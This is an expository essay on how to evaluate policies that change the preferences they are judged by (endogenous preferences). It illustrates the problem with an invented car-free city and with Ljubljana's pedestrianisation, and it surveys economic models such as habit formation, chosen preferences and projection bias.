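# Evaluating actions that change the preferences they are judged by

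## Why evaluation takes preferences as fixed, and what fails when they change

Economists, philosophers and policy analysts often judge an action by how well its results satisfy the preferences of the people it affects. Some actions also change those preferences. Schooling changes what pupils later want to read, and a city's street plan can change how its residents like to travel. The action then partly determines the standard used to judge it, and two careful evaluators can reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. Economists call this the problem of endogenous preferences and have discussed it since at least the early 1970s, mainly in welfare economics, which studies which outcomes are better for people. Philosophers face the same problem in theories of well-being.

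### Preferences, utility and welfare

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is a subjective comparison of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". It belongs to an agent, unlike the claim that X is better than Y, and it compares two things, unlike the claim that X is good. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles 1998), an economist's survey of how markets and other institutions shape people, uses the word more broadly to mean the attributes that, together with a person's beliefs and capacities, account for what she does in a given situation. These include tastes, habits, addictions and moral commitments. A value is a relatively lasting conviction about what matters, from which many particular preferences follow. For example, someone who values street life will tend to prefer benches to parking bays and slow traffic to fast.

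Preferences are exogenous if the action under evaluation does not affect them, and endogenous if the action helps to form or change them. The same preference can therefore be exogenous to one decision and endogenous to another. If a man's taste for loud music fades with age, his preferences change, but they are exogenous to the decision to repaint the concert hall because repainting does not affect them. An evaluator may still have to decide which year's tastes to use.

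Economists represent preferences with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number $u(X)$ to each option so that $u(X) > u(Y)$ exactly when a person prefers X to Y. Such a rule exists only if her preferences are complete (she can rank any two options or call them equal) and transitive (if she ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, she ranks X at least as high as Z). An ordinal utility function records only the order, so 10 and 6 carry the same information as 1,000 and 6. To measure how strongly a person prefers one thing to another, economists look at her choices among lotteries, a method from Frank Ramsey and from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If she is indifferent between getting Y for certain and a coin toss between X and Z, her utility for Y is halfway between her utilities for X and Z. The sizes of the gaps between the numbers are then meaningful, but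 the zero point and the unit are still conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Two utility functions therefore share no unit, even when both belong to the same person at different dates. *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous* (Mattauch and Hepburn, 2016) points out that utility also does not measure happiness. It only represents people's preferences among options.

Welfare is what is good for a person. On the preference-satisfaction view, she has more of it the more she gets what she prefers. Rival views judge it by her material conditions or by mental states such as happiness. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) conclude that welfare is not preference satisfaction, because people care about things other than their own good and false beliefs lead them to prefer what is worse for them. They defend economists' use of preferences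 to measure welfare more modestly: when people are attending to their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for them. This defense helps less once preferences change, because somebody still has to decide which evidence to trust when a person's preferences this year conflict with her preferences five years later.

### The standard procedure

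With these pieces in hand, evaluation takes four steps:

1. List the options.
2. Predict the outcome of each.
3. Score each outcome by the preferences of the people it affects.
4. Choose the option with the highest score.

Cost-benefit analysis is the most familiar way to evaluate actions by people's preferences. Its practitioners infer preferences from what people are willing to pay, then add up the amounts. Many theorists add a step before the scoring, called preference laundering, in which they correct observed preferences for error or bias to find those that should count.

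Let $x_a$ be the outcome of option $a$, and let $U(x; q)$ be the score of outcome $x$ under preferences $q$. The evaluator picks the option with the largest $U(x_a; q)$. Only the outcome has a subscript, because the preferences are assumed not to depend on the option. This is the assumption of exogenous preferences, and it enters at step 3. Without it, $q$ becomes $q_a$, so each option has its own associated preferences, by which all the other options can also be scored.

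### Why economists kept the assumption

Economists knew that tastes change, but they kept treating preferences as exogenous largely because this lets them judge a policy by the citizens' own standard. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) calls this aim normative individualism. Economists judge an economic system by the preferences of the individuals who live under it, without adding their own opinions about which goods are worth having. He makes an exception for questions of fair distribution, where even traditional welfare economics needs some collective judgement. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2020) describes a similar ambition as anti-paternalist, meaning that economists should override a person's view of what she wants only where that serves the interests of others.

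Von Weizsäcker compares preferences to votes in a secret ballot. A vote counts whatever led the voter to cast it, and nobody may strike it out because she got her politics from her father. In welfare economics, preferences likewise mark out the decisions that are the citizen's to make, and the economist deliberately does not ask where those preferences came from. Treating preferences as exogenous does not assume that people are selfish, since the preferences can include any amount of concern for others.

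If the economic system itself shapes what people want, then the economist, in von Weizsäcker's comparison, is like someone who measures a table with a rod whose length depends on the length of the table. He believes his colleagues clung to fixed preferences because they saw no other way to keep normative individualism. In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker even proposed that everybody has the same preferences, and that attributing a difference in behaviour to a difference in taste explains nothing. Von Weizsäcker's own approach starts from the idea that a changing rod may still be useful to someone who knows how it changes, and he supports it with theorems about sequences of improvements.

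Bowles credits the assumption of fixed preferences with other merits. It provides one minimal framework for a wide range of public questions, and it reflects both a prudent dislike of social engineering of the psyche and how little anyone knows about the effect of policy on tastes. It also makes it harder to explain away awkward behaviour as a change of taste, or to avoid hard questions about scarcity by supposing that human wants can be remade. But he argues that the assumption is unrealistic. In one experiment he describes, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke had people perform different sets of tasks and then looked for changes in apparently unrelated attitudes. In less than four hours, the tasks had shifted people's opinions on the best way to organise a work group, and even their abstract values about the individual and society. Bowles concedes that little of the evidence on economic institutions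 would convince a confirmed sceptic and that nobody understands well how people acquire their preferences. He still judges that reason and evidence together strongly suggest that preferences are endogenous.

If he is right, economists who ignore the effect can "neither accurately predict nor coherently evaluate" the results of a new policy. Their predictions go wrong at step 2, because people with new preferences behave differently. Their evaluation goes wrong at step 3, and more information about behaviour does not fix it.

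### A city centre with and without cars

An invented example shows the problem at step 3. At time t, a city council has to decide whether to ban cars from the centre. To exclude other difficulties, suppose that all residents have the same preferences and know at t exactly what a car-free centre would be like, including the delivery times and the noise. Suppose also that a ban would change their preferences, so that by a later time, t+1, they would care less about driving to the door and more about what goes on in the street. Their before-preferences are the ones they have at t, and their after-preferences are the ones they would have at t+1 if the council imposed the ban.

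| | Cars stay | Car-free centre |
|---|---|---|
| Before-preferences (t) | 10 | 6 |
| After-preferences (t+1) | 5 | 8 |

A council that scores the options by before-preferences keeps the cars, 10 to 6, while one that scores them by after-preferences bans the cars, 8 to 5. Both have followed all four steps for the same residents and streets, and neither has made an error of fact or arithmetic. They differ in their standpoint, the set of preferences they use to rank the options. The procedure needs a standpoint but provides no way to choose one. Nobody notices this gap when preferences are exogenous, because both options then leave residents with the same preferences.

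The table's two rows have no common unit, so scores can't be compared between them. Cars score 10 with the people who would live with them, and the ban scores 8 with the people who would live with it, but this doesn't show that the ban leaves the city worse off. Doubling both numbers in the lower row would turn the 8 into a 16 and still represent exactly the same after-preferences.

Laundering may not remove the conflict, because the residents are already fully informed and have no error to correct. They could still adjust their present wants to match the wants they are going to have, but the philosopher Krister Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), thinks that this works only for some attitudes. A man may want to marry on condition that he would still want it once married, and if he learns that he would not, he stops wanting to marry. Ideals don't depend on such a condition.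 Bykvist wants to be honest even in a future in which he has stopped caring about honesty. A resident who thinks that people should be free to drive where they like may hold that view in the same way, and learning that she will later abandon it gives her no reason to abandon it now.

If the council keeps the cars instead, preferences follow their baseline, the course they would have taken without a ban. Suppose this baseline is constant, so the residents go on scoring cars at 10 and the ban at 6, and they are content. Each policy then scores higher than the other by the preferences that prevail under it. Von Weizsäcker describes the same pattern for a consumer who prefers whichever of two baskets of goods she is used to. He asks whether the economist should then advise everybody to stay where they are, and he finds this hard to square with a discipline that has always been reform-minded.

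### Three ways for the standpoints to line up

The reversal in the car-free city is only one possibility. Bykvist sets out the possibilities in small grids of numbers, like the table above. Each row represents the attitudes a person would have in one possible life, and each column represents a life she might assess. He does not assume at the outset that scores in different rows are on the same scale.

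In his simplest grid, the person scores two lives at 10 and 5 if the first comes about, and at 20 and 10 if the second does. The first life comes out ahead either way. Changes like this don't affect the ranking, so an evaluator can treat preferences as if they were exogenous. They can still cause problems for anyone who wants to know whether a life is good, and not only whether it is better than another. Bykvist gives a case in which the scores are 0 and −2 if the first life comes about, and 8 and 6 if the second does. The person prefers the first life in both cases. Yet she is neutral towards the first life if she leads it (0), and in favour of the second if she leads that one (6). Suppose that a life is good for someone exactly when she would favour it while leading it. The second life is then good for her and the first is not, so the first can hardly be the better one, despite her preference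 for it. Bykvist concludes that we should give up the principle that preferences over two lives determine which is better. A council that only has to rank its options, and that accepts preferences as the guide, does not have to give it up.

The car-free city is a self-endorsing change, in which people approve afterwards of an action they opposed beforehand. Von Weizsäcker thinks such changes are common in market economies, where an entrepreneur may carry out a project that most people would have voted down but approve of once it exists. In Bykvist's example, a philosopher choosing between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden will prefer whichever life he picks. Unlike in the city, both options change the preferences. In such cases, later approval is weak evidence for the action. A survey at t+1 would find the residents pleased with the ban, but they would also have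 been pleased with the cars if the city had kept them.

In a self-undermining change, by contrast, people reject an action they wanted beforehand. Bykvist describes a single woman who would like to be married, but who would adopt exacting ideals of marriage once married and then prefer to be single. In his numbers, whichever life she chooses scores two points lower than the alternative: −2 against 0 in one case, and 6 against 8 in the other. The city would have this problem if residents campaigned for the ban and then, after living with it, wanted the traffic back. If their preferences reversed each time, a council that always followed current opinion would ban cars, readmit them and ban them again, with majority support at every vote. Regret would follow either choice, so it is as poor a guide here as approval was for the philosopher.

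### What people will prefer, and whether it counts

The council faces a factual question about what residents will prefer at t+1. In *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (1978), the organisation theorist James March described rational choice as resting on two guesses, one about future consequences and one about future preferences. By then, two decades of behavioural studies had changed how theorists handled the first guess, but work on the second had only recently begun.

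The council also has to decide whether the preferences of t+1 should count at t, and for how much, which no forecast can settle. Even if it knew for certain that residents would come to score the car-free centre at 8, it would still have to decide whether this is a reason to impose the ban on people who now score it at 6. The council needs a forecast whichever way it decides. If it judges by after-preferences, it has to estimate them before anyone holds them. Even if it judges purely by before-preferences, it needs some idea of after-preferences at step 2, because how many people visit the centre and how many obey the ban will depend on what residents want once the ban is in force.

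## Telling a change of preference from a change of belief or circumstance

By stipulation, the residents of the invented city knew every relevant fact at t and still changed their preferences, ranking the options differently at t+1. An evaluator of a real policy sees only what people do and what they tell interviewers, and both can change while preferences stay the same.

Economists commonly model a choice by supposing that a person picks, from the options open to her, the option $a$ with the largest value of

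$$\sum_x P(x \mid a)\,u(x),$$

where $P(x \mid a)$ is how likely she thinks outcome $x$ is if she picks $a$, and $u(x)$ is her utility for that outcome. If the city raises parking charges or opens a tram line, it changes her options. If she reads the tram timetable, her beliefs $P$ may change. Only a change in $u$ is a change of preference in the sense that makes trouble for the council. Everyday speech blurs this. A woman who learns that the tram takes ten minutes and not thirty will say that she now prefers the tram, though she still wants what she always wanted, which is to get home quickly.

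The distinction matters because conflicts between earlier and later judgements are easier to resolve when they come from a change of belief or circumstance. If residents opposed a ban through ignorance, the council can side with their better-informed judgement. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, a survey of how economists model unstable preferences, considers it clear that preferences formed with complete information should be the benchmark, even if we call the earlier ones different preferences. If the council improved the scheme after residents objected, their earlier and later judgements are about different schemes. The council faces two conflicting standpoints, with no error in either, only if $u$ itself has changed.

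### Ljubljana before and after

Ljubljana, the capital of Slovenia, looks like a real version of the invented city. In 2007 a protester slapped the new mayor, Zoran Janković, outside the town hall over his plan to close the centre to cars, according to the Big Issue's *People protested when this capital city went car-free. Now they love it*. Janković went ahead, and the latest survey the magazine mentions found that 97 per cent of residents wanted to keep the pedestrian centre. Bicycle Network, an Australian cycling group, says in *From Leuven to Ljubljana* that only 40 per cent of the population favoured removing cars at the time of the plan. A rise from 40 to 97 per cent would be a very large self-endorsing change.

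The 40 per cent is weak evidence. Bicycle Network names no survey for it, and Vlado Babić, a former undersecretary in Ljubljana's environmental protection department, says in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *It’s not about money. It’s about political will* that the city polled residents beforehand and found a vast majority in favour of the pedestrian zones. The accounts differ, perhaps because they concern different stages of the work. The Big Issue puts the closure in September 2007. The ethnologist Saša Poljak Istenič writes in *Reviving Public Spaces through Cycling and Gardening* (2016) that the core of the centre has been closed to motor vehicles since 2012, and Travel Tomorrow dates the closure of Slovenska cesta, a main traffic artery, to 2015.

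A loud protest does not show that most people object. In *Who's afraid of pedestrianisation?*, a study of residents in Barcelona, Nello-Deakin, Sancho Vallvé and Akinci (2024) observe that pedestrianisation schemes typically attract loud opposition, but that it is often unclear whether the opponents represent the general population.

Measured support also depends on what a survey asks. Uršič (2012), in *Med deklarativnostjo in aktivizmom*, reports a 2009 survey of Ljubljana and its region. About 78 per cent of respondents agreed that bicycles and public transport should have priority over other vehicles, and 83 per cent supported more park-and-ride sites. But 54 per cent opposed a charge for each car trip into the centre, and 51 per cent opposed a paid permit for driving there. Uršič's explanation is that people support sustainable transport in principle and consider the time, effort and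 money only when a measure affects their own journeys. If he is right, approval could rise simply because residents found that a measure took less time, effort or money than they had feared.

A repeat survey might have recorded the change as it happened. Uršič, Zorman and colleagues (2012), in *Spreminjanje ureditve javnega prometa v Ljubljani in ljubljanski regiji*, questioned 1,069 people in January 2009 and 1,245 in April 2012. Their first round came more than a year after the 2007 closure. Because they drew a new random sample from the same areas each time, they could track the population but not individuals. They also note that new transport infrastructure had changed how people understood some of the questions between the rounds, a difficulty that any such study will meet.

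### Why approval might rise while preferences stay put

If many people in Ljubljana did move from opposition to approval, the simplest explanation is that the city changed their options. Poljak Istenič told the Big Issue that the early fears were not baseless, since residents worried about getting to their apartments and bringing groceries home. The city then ran free electric vehicles for people with limited mobility, built an underground garage for residents' cars and let delivery vans in during the early morning. It also added bridges and a bike-share scheme. Urban Solutions Journal's *Ljubljana* says the city offered better alternatives "instead of removing options for mobility". A resident who objected to losing her parking space but is content with the garage may not have changed her preferences.

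The behavioural figures can be read the same way. Car journeys fell from 58 per cent of the total in 2003 to roughly 39 per cent, while journeys on foot rose from 19 to roughly 35 per cent. Matic Sopotnik, an official in the city's transport department, gave an explanation based on circumstances when he told the Big Issue that most families now own one car, where they might once have owned two or three, because they don't need the others.

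Sopotnik attributes the original resistance to people's beliefs. He recalls that everybody said the city was going to die, and says people fear change because they don't know how it will turn out. Once they see it going well, they change their minds. On this account, the opponents made a bad forecast and revised it after seeing ten years of busy cafés.

A moving reference point could produce the same pattern without any new information. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of choice, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often the status quo, and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Take a resident who values driving to her door at 6 and quiet streets at 4, and who counts losses double. Before the ban, she sees a loss of 12 against a gain of 4, and opposes it. Some years later, the quiet streets are her reference point. Letting the cars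 back in would now mean a loss of 8 against a gain of 6, so she opposes that too, and joins the 97 per cent. Her underlying values have not changed. In general, if driving is worth $d$ and quiet is worth $q$, anyone who counts losses double will oppose both the ban and its repeal whenever $q$ lies between $d/2$ and $2d$.

Whether this counts as a change of preference depends partly on definition, because her ranking of the two city centres has reversed but the rule that generates it has not changed. An evaluator who thinks the doubling is a mistake can remove it and favour the centre with cars, 6 to 4. One who thinks losses really are worse for people has no such correction to make and is left with two conflicting rankings.

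The question may also be answered by different people. Over a decade, some residents who couldn't do without a car will have moved out, and others will have moved in because they liked the quiet. Approval would then rise even if nobody changed their mind.

A true change of preference, by contrast, would mean that residents knew exactly how pleasant the riverbank would be, cared little about it, and later came to care more. One man told Poljak Istenič that he knew of nothing more beautiful than sitting there with a sandwich and watching the ducks. He may have acquired this taste from the new riverbank, or he may always have had it.

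### Tests that separate the explanations

One test is to give people the facts without carrying out the policy. If opposition fades, it rested on beliefs. Ljubljana did something like this when it produced postcards showing what the project might achieve. Babić credits them with winning a lot of support. A proper experiment would send the postcards to a random half of households and compare support in the two halves.

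People can learn some facts only through experience. Jacobs quotes the economist James Mirrlees on visiting the Taj Mahal, who says that a visitor can't know beforehand what it will be like, but once there she is much less uncertain about her tastes. Economists who hold the "discovered preference" hypothesis conclude that she had a stable preference all along and discovered it by visiting. Others think that people construct many of their preferences at the moment of choice, in which case she had no existing preference to discover. Jacobs points out that the discovery hypothesis cannot be refuted unless its defenders specify how much feedback, incentive and opportunity to learn a person needs before her true preferences appear. Otherwise, they can always attribute a persistent anomaly to too little practice.

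The council could also reverse the policy. If people drive again as soon as the cars return, they were probably responding to circumstances. If they go on walking, the ban has changed them, but the change may be in their beliefs rather than their preferences. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. Late collections roughly doubled, and stayed at that level after the centres abolished the fine. One explanation is that parents stopped feeling obliged to the staff. Another is that parents had learned from the small fine that lateness was not so serious, and still believed this after the fine ended.

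People who move away provide a test that doesn't require reversing the change. They face the same streets and prices as their new neighbours, so any remaining difference in behaviour must come from something they brought with them. That could be a preference, but it could also be knowledge or a trait that led them to choose their old city.

Comparing residents with a baseline group of similar people whom the policy did not reach filters out changes that would have happened anyway. If cycling became fashionable across Slovenia, the change would also appear in a town that kept its cars.

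Reversals, movers and baseline groups can therefore isolate a lasting change in people, but they can't separate preferences from beliefs, because beliefs last too. To do that, an evaluator has to measure or control beliefs. She can't rely on asking people which changed. Jacobs cites a suggestion by Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod that people with limited powers of reasoning may do well to treat new information as new preferences. Conversely, he adds, someone who wants to see herself as consistent may attribute a new taste to new circumstances. Choices alone are also ambiguous, because a person whose choices fit no single ranking may have changed her preferences or may be choosing inconsistently. A test for either has to assume that the other isn't happening.

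### Movers, Germans, pupils and incentives

Mattauch and Hepburn draw on a 2010 study by Rachel Weinberger and Frank Goetzke of Americans who moved from cities with good public transport to cities that depend on cars. The movers tended to own fewer vehicles than others there, which Weinberger and Goetzke attribute to preferences learned in the old city. The study controls well for current circumstances. It controls less well for self-selection, since people who never liked driving are more likely to have lived somewhere with good trains. It also does not rule out a difference in belief, since a former New Yorker may simply know that life without a second car is possible. Mattauch and Hepburn add that research has not settled whether people learn these preferences from the streets themselves or from the people they meet there.

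Christopher Severen and Arthur van Benthem avoided much of the selection problem in a 2022 study of petrol prices, which teenagers do not choose. Americans who reached driving age during the oil crises of the 1970s still drove less in 2000. Using price differences between states and years, they found that higher prices at ages 15 to 18 generally had the same kind of effect, which they could not explain by income, recessions or a failure to learn to drive. They concluded that the high prices had probably shaped either people's preferences for driving or their lasting impression of what driving costs. Their data could not rule out the second explanation, which is a change of belief.

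**East and West Germans.** Germany's division put one population under two economic systems for about 45 years. In 2007, Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln used a large household panel to compare the two groups after reunification. Interviewers had asked how far the state, rather than private forces, should be responsible for people's financial security in situations such as unemployment, sickness and old age. East Germans favoured the state more, even after the economists allowed for income and other sources of self-interest. The gap was widest among older people, who had lived longest under communism, and it was narrowing at a rate that would close it in one to two generations. A 2023 study by Fuchs-Schündeln and Mariia Bondar found that a gap remained nearly three decades after reunification.

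This is evidence of a lasting difference, but beliefs may account for much of it. East Germans were also more likely to think that social conditions determine a person's chances in life, and anyone who thinks so has a reason to want a generous state, whatever her preferences. In 2020, Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed that the two regions already differed before Germany was divided, with a larger working class and more left-wing voters in the future East, and that the millions who fled west before the Berlin Wall went up were not a random sample. Communism may therefore explain less of the gap than a simple comparison suggests, though these findings don't show that it had no effect.

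Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new school textbooks in different provinces in different years. Davide Cantoni and four colleagues surveyed almost 2,000 students at Peking University, some taught from the old books and some from the new, and published the results in 2017. Because the dates varied, they could compare students of similar age from different provinces and students of different cohorts from the same province. Of the four designs, this one therefore shows most clearly that the policy caused the change. Students taught from the new books thought better of China's system of government and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. The evidence on their behaviour was mixed.

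The obvious explanation here is that the students' beliefs changed. A textbook makes assertions, and whether officials serve the public or markets serve the poor is largely a question of fact. The study shows that a state can change the attitudes by which its citizens will later judge it, but not that the students came to want different things for their country. Students at one elite university also may not respond as others do.

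Governments often pay or fine people to get them to contribute more to a common purpose. A 2012 review by Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polania-Reyes found that this often backfires. The drop in generosity need not involve new preferences, because an incentive also changes how people understand the situation. A payment for giving blood, for example, makes it look like a sale. But according to Mattauch and Hepburn, the review includes nine experiments in which the effect persisted after the treatment, which Bowles and Polania-Reyes take as a sign that people had learned new preferences. Experimenters can hold prices and rules constant far better in a laboratory than anyone can in a city, but they control beliefs less well. A participant who has watched others respond to fines may still expect them to be selfish, and give less for that reason alone.

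Together, these studies make it hard to argue that institutions affect people only temporarily, but they do not show how much of the lasting effect is a change in preferences. The distinction may not matter much for predicting behaviour, since a lasting belief and a lasting taste can have the same effects. It matters a great deal for evaluation, because the council can correct a false belief, while a new taste is not an error to be corrected.

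### One utility function with experience inside it

An economist who wants to keep goals fixed can do better than to attribute every result to beliefs. In their 1977 article *De gustibus non est disputandum*, George Stigler and Gary Becker accepted that people come to enjoy different things, and argued that this needs no change in preferences. Jacobs sets out how. In their model, people don't get utility from the goods they buy. They get it from more basic things, such as relaxation or the appreciation of music, which they produce at home using goods, time and skill:

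$$U = U(Z_1, \dots, Z_n), \qquad Z_j = f_j(x_j, t_j, H).$$

Here $Z_j$ is one of the basic things, $x_j$ and $t_j$ are the goods and time a person puts into it, and $H$ is her human capital, the skill and experience she has accumulated. A woman who listens to a lot of opera builds up $H$, so each further hour yields more appreciation. Because the same amount of appreciation now takes less time and fewer goods, she chooses more of it. The function $U$ has not changed, though she looks like someone with a growing taste for opera.

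The model reduces to a simple form, $U(c, s)$, in which $c$ is what she consumes now and $s$ is her accumulated experience. Models of habit usually build $s$ out of past consumption, with the distant past counting for less:

$$s_t = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \beta^j c_{t-j}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1.$$

If $\beta$ is one half and she went to four operas in each of the past two years, last year's operas add 2 to her stock of experience and those from the year before add 1. A larger stock of opera experience makes the next performance worth more to her, whereas a larger stock of experience with expensive restaurants usually makes the same dinner less satisfying, because she is used to it.

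Stigler and Becker could explain harmful addictions with this approach, as well as the love of opera. A drug destroys the capacity to feel well without it, and if a person's demand for feeling well is inelastic, she takes more as each dose does less. They explained customs by the specialised skill people have in following them, and fashions by a stable wish for distinction, which a new style satisfies only until other people adopt it. Frans Spinnewyn later showed that their approach is equivalent to a model in which people form habits and foresee them, so the evidence on habits bears on it too. In such models, people who foresee that they will get used to luxury raise their spending only slowly when their income rises, and researchers have found this slow adjustment in American data. Studies of household spending in several countries have also found strong habit effects, although Jacobs lists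 others that found none.

Critics complain that the model can explain too much. Tyler Cowen observed that saying listening to music makes it more relaxing for a person is hardly less arbitrary than saying listening gives her a taste for it. Joel Sobel added that the economist is free to choose the level of human capital, the production functions and even the basic goods. Jacobs concludes that the approach in its pure form is practically irrefutable, and so no better than saying that tastes can change in any way. Whether a change is described as one in tastes or in human capital, the description needs a theory of what experience does to people.

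A more pointed objection is that addicts should be content if they are carrying out a plan that maximises a stable utility function, yet some check themselves into clinics. Becker replied in 1992 that a person can make the best choice given what she knows about her chances of becoming addicted, and still be unlucky. This explains regret over a bad outcome, but it does not explain as well the conflict Thomas Schelling and others had described, in which an addict wants the drug and at the same time wants not to take it.

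The council's problem is different again, because it needs to know which evaluation should count. Let $s = 0$ for residents who have never lived in a car-free centre and $s = 1$ for those who have done so for some years. The council's table then becomes

$$U(\text{cars}, 0) = 10, \quad U(\text{ban}, 0) = 6, \quad U(\text{cars}, 1) = 5, \quad U(\text{ban}, 1) = 8.$$

This is a single fixed function, and nobody's preferences have changed. But the council still has to decide whether to compare the options at $s = 0$, which favours the cars, or at $s = 1$, which favours the ban.

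Stigler and Becker could answer that it should do neither, and should compare whole histories. Keeping the cars gives 10 every year, since experience stays at 0. The ban gives 6 at first and 8 later, so a resident who plans ahead prefers the cars. Comparing numbers at different levels of experience requires a common scale. Her choices could supply one, because she could rank lotteries over entire histories, including the experience she would gain in each.

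Her ranking of these histories may depend on the date at which she makes it. Suppose we ask her at t, and again at t+1, to choose between thirty years of driving to the door and thirty years of a car-free centre, each with the tastes that go with it. If she gives the same answer both times, the redescription succeeds, and a single standpoint covers both dates. Her new taste is then like a pianist's liking for harder pieces, an acquired capacity that serves an unchanged aim. If she picks driving at t and the car-free centre at t+1, no single ranking of histories represents her at both dates. An economist can restore a fixed function by writing $U(\text{history}, s)$, but must then choose $s$ again, this time to rank histories rather than city centres.

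So the redescription works when the earlier and later person agree about whole lives and differ only in what they are good at enjoying. Much of what people call taste may be like this. A woman who loves opera at forty would have wanted to enjoy her evenings at fifteen too. Convictions are harder to redescribe this way. A resident who thinks people should be free to drive where they like, and later comes to think that streets belong to children, has not become more skilled at producing something she always wanted. Her earlier and later selves can each consider both histories in full and still disagree.

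### Choosing what to want

In a more recent group of models, economists accept that preferences change and suppose that people have some choice in the matter. Jacobs describes a simple one by Yew-Kwang Ng and Jianguo Wang:

$$U = V(x, a) - K(\Delta a).$$

The person chooses both her consumption $x$ and a parameter $a$ of her own preferences, such as how materialistic to be. $V$ is the utility she gets from $x$ with those preferences, and $K$ is the cost of changing them by $\Delta a$. She changes them until the cost of a little more change equals the utility it would add. In this model, poor people have a reason to become less materialistic, because they gain utility by valuing what is easy to get. Jacobs thinks it unrealistic that people can adjust their tastes freely and deliberately, but allows that unconscious processes may, within limits, produce the same result. For example, someone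 who can't afford a house may persuade herself that she never wanted one.

Ng and Wang's person judges each outcome entirely by the preferences she would have once she got there. Douglas Bernheim, Luca Braghieri, Alejandro Martínez-Marquina and David Zuckerman, in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, published in 2021, let her present outlook count as well. In their theory, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. When a person considers a future outcome, she puts some weight on her current worldview and some on the one she expects to have. They call the trait that fixes these weights mindset flexibility. In a simplified version with one future period, her score for an outcome $x$ is

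$$(1 - \lambda)\,u(x; \text{current worldview}) + \lambda\,u(x; \text{future worldview}),$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0, for someone who judges everything as she does today, to 1, for someone who defers completely to the person she will become.

Suppose the residents of the invented city can choose their outlook in this way. Using the council's numbers, a resident who keeps her old outlook once the ban is in force scores the city at 6. If she adopts the new one, she scores it at $6(1 - \lambda) + 8\lambda$, or $6 + 2\lambda$. Anyone with even slight flexibility will therefore adopt the new outlook. This could explain how a policy wins people over without giving them new information. Unlike an explanation based only on learning, it also predicts that equally well-informed people will change their outlook at different rates, depending on how flexible they are.

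If the residents could choose the policy along with the outlook, they would keep their cars. Staying as they are scores 10, and the ban with the new outlook scores at most 8. But this result depends on the arbitrary unit of the after-preferences. Doubling the after-preference numbers gives the ban a score of $6(1 - \lambda) + 16\lambda = 6 + 10\lambda$, which exceeds 10 for everyone with a flexibility $\lambda$ above 0.4. A theorist who wants to explain behaviour can choose the unit that best fits how people choose. The council could use that unit and measure each resident's $\lambda$ to learn who is likely to accept the ban. It would still have no reason to think that a stubborn resident gives her future outlook too little weight, or that a flexible one gives it too much.

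## Predicting what the affected people will prefer afterwards

A council that wants to know how residents would rank the two city centres at t+1 can ask them to predict their own later preferences. It can also ask people who already live in a car-free city, close the centre to cars for a trial period, or build a model of how experience shapes taste. All four methods can mislead, but in different ways, so the council can sometimes use one to check another.

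### Asking people to predict their own preferences

The cheapest method is a survey at t, in which an interviewer describes the car-free centre and asks residents how they expect to feel about it after living with it for five years. But people tend to underestimate how much their tastes will change. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) call this projection bias and argue that people usually do foresee the direction of the change.

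They illustrate it with an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Some workers chose in the late afternoon, when they were hungry, and others just after lunch. The snack would also arrive at one of these two times. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, over fruit.

| | Will be hungry at delivery | Will be full at delivery |
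|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Workers who were hungry but expected to be full later adjusted in the right direction, from 78 to 42 per cent, though not all the way to the 26 per cent among those who were full at both times. Inexperience can't explain the remaining gap, since everyone has been hungry before.

Loewenstein and his colleagues put the idea into a formula. Let $u(c, s)$ be the value of an experience $c$ to someone in state $s$, where the state covers whatever shapes her tastes, such as hunger or habit. If she is now in state $s'$ and tries to predict how she will value $c$ in state $s$, her prediction is

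$$\tilde{u}(c, s \mid s') = (1 - \alpha)\,u(c, s) + \alpha\,u(c, s').$$

The predicted value is $(1 - \alpha)$ times the later value plus $\alpha$ times the present value. Someone with $\alpha = 0$ predicts perfectly, and someone with $\alpha = 1$ expects her tastes not to change.

In the invented city, residents score cars at 10 and a car-free centre at 6 beforehand, and would score them at 5 and 8 afterwards. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they predict that they will score cars at $0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 10 = 7.5$ and the car-free centre at $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 6 = 7$. They see that cars will lose some of their appeal, but wrongly expect to still prefer them. For any $\alpha$, they predict $5 + 5\alpha$ for cars and $8 - 2\alpha$ for the car-free centre, so they predict the ranking correctly only if $\alpha$ is below 3/7, or about 0.43.

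The formula has the same form as the one for mindset flexibility, with $\lambda = 1 - \alpha$, but projection bias, unlike low flexibility, is a mistake about a fact. The result again depends on the arbitrary unit of the after-preferences, so doubling both of them moves the threshold from 3/7 to 0.6.

Read and van Leeuwen's results give a rough estimate of $\alpha$. If we treat the percentages as utilities, the hungry workers' choices imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.31, and the full workers' choices about 0.42. An experiment by Leaf Van Boven, David Dunning and George Loewenstein gives a slightly higher figure. Students who had received a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to part with it, while those without one would pay only $1.85. Each group then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. Owners guessed $3.93 and non-owners $4.39, which implies an $\alpha$ of about 0.45. These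 estimates fall on both sides of 3/7, so a council with a similar case couldn't rely on residents to predict even which option they would prefer. But there is no reason to expect $\alpha$ to be the same for streets as for snacks, and Loewenstein and his colleagues doubt that it is the same for thirst as for cocaine addiction.

A council with an estimate of $\alpha$ could correct the predictions by solving the formula for the later value:

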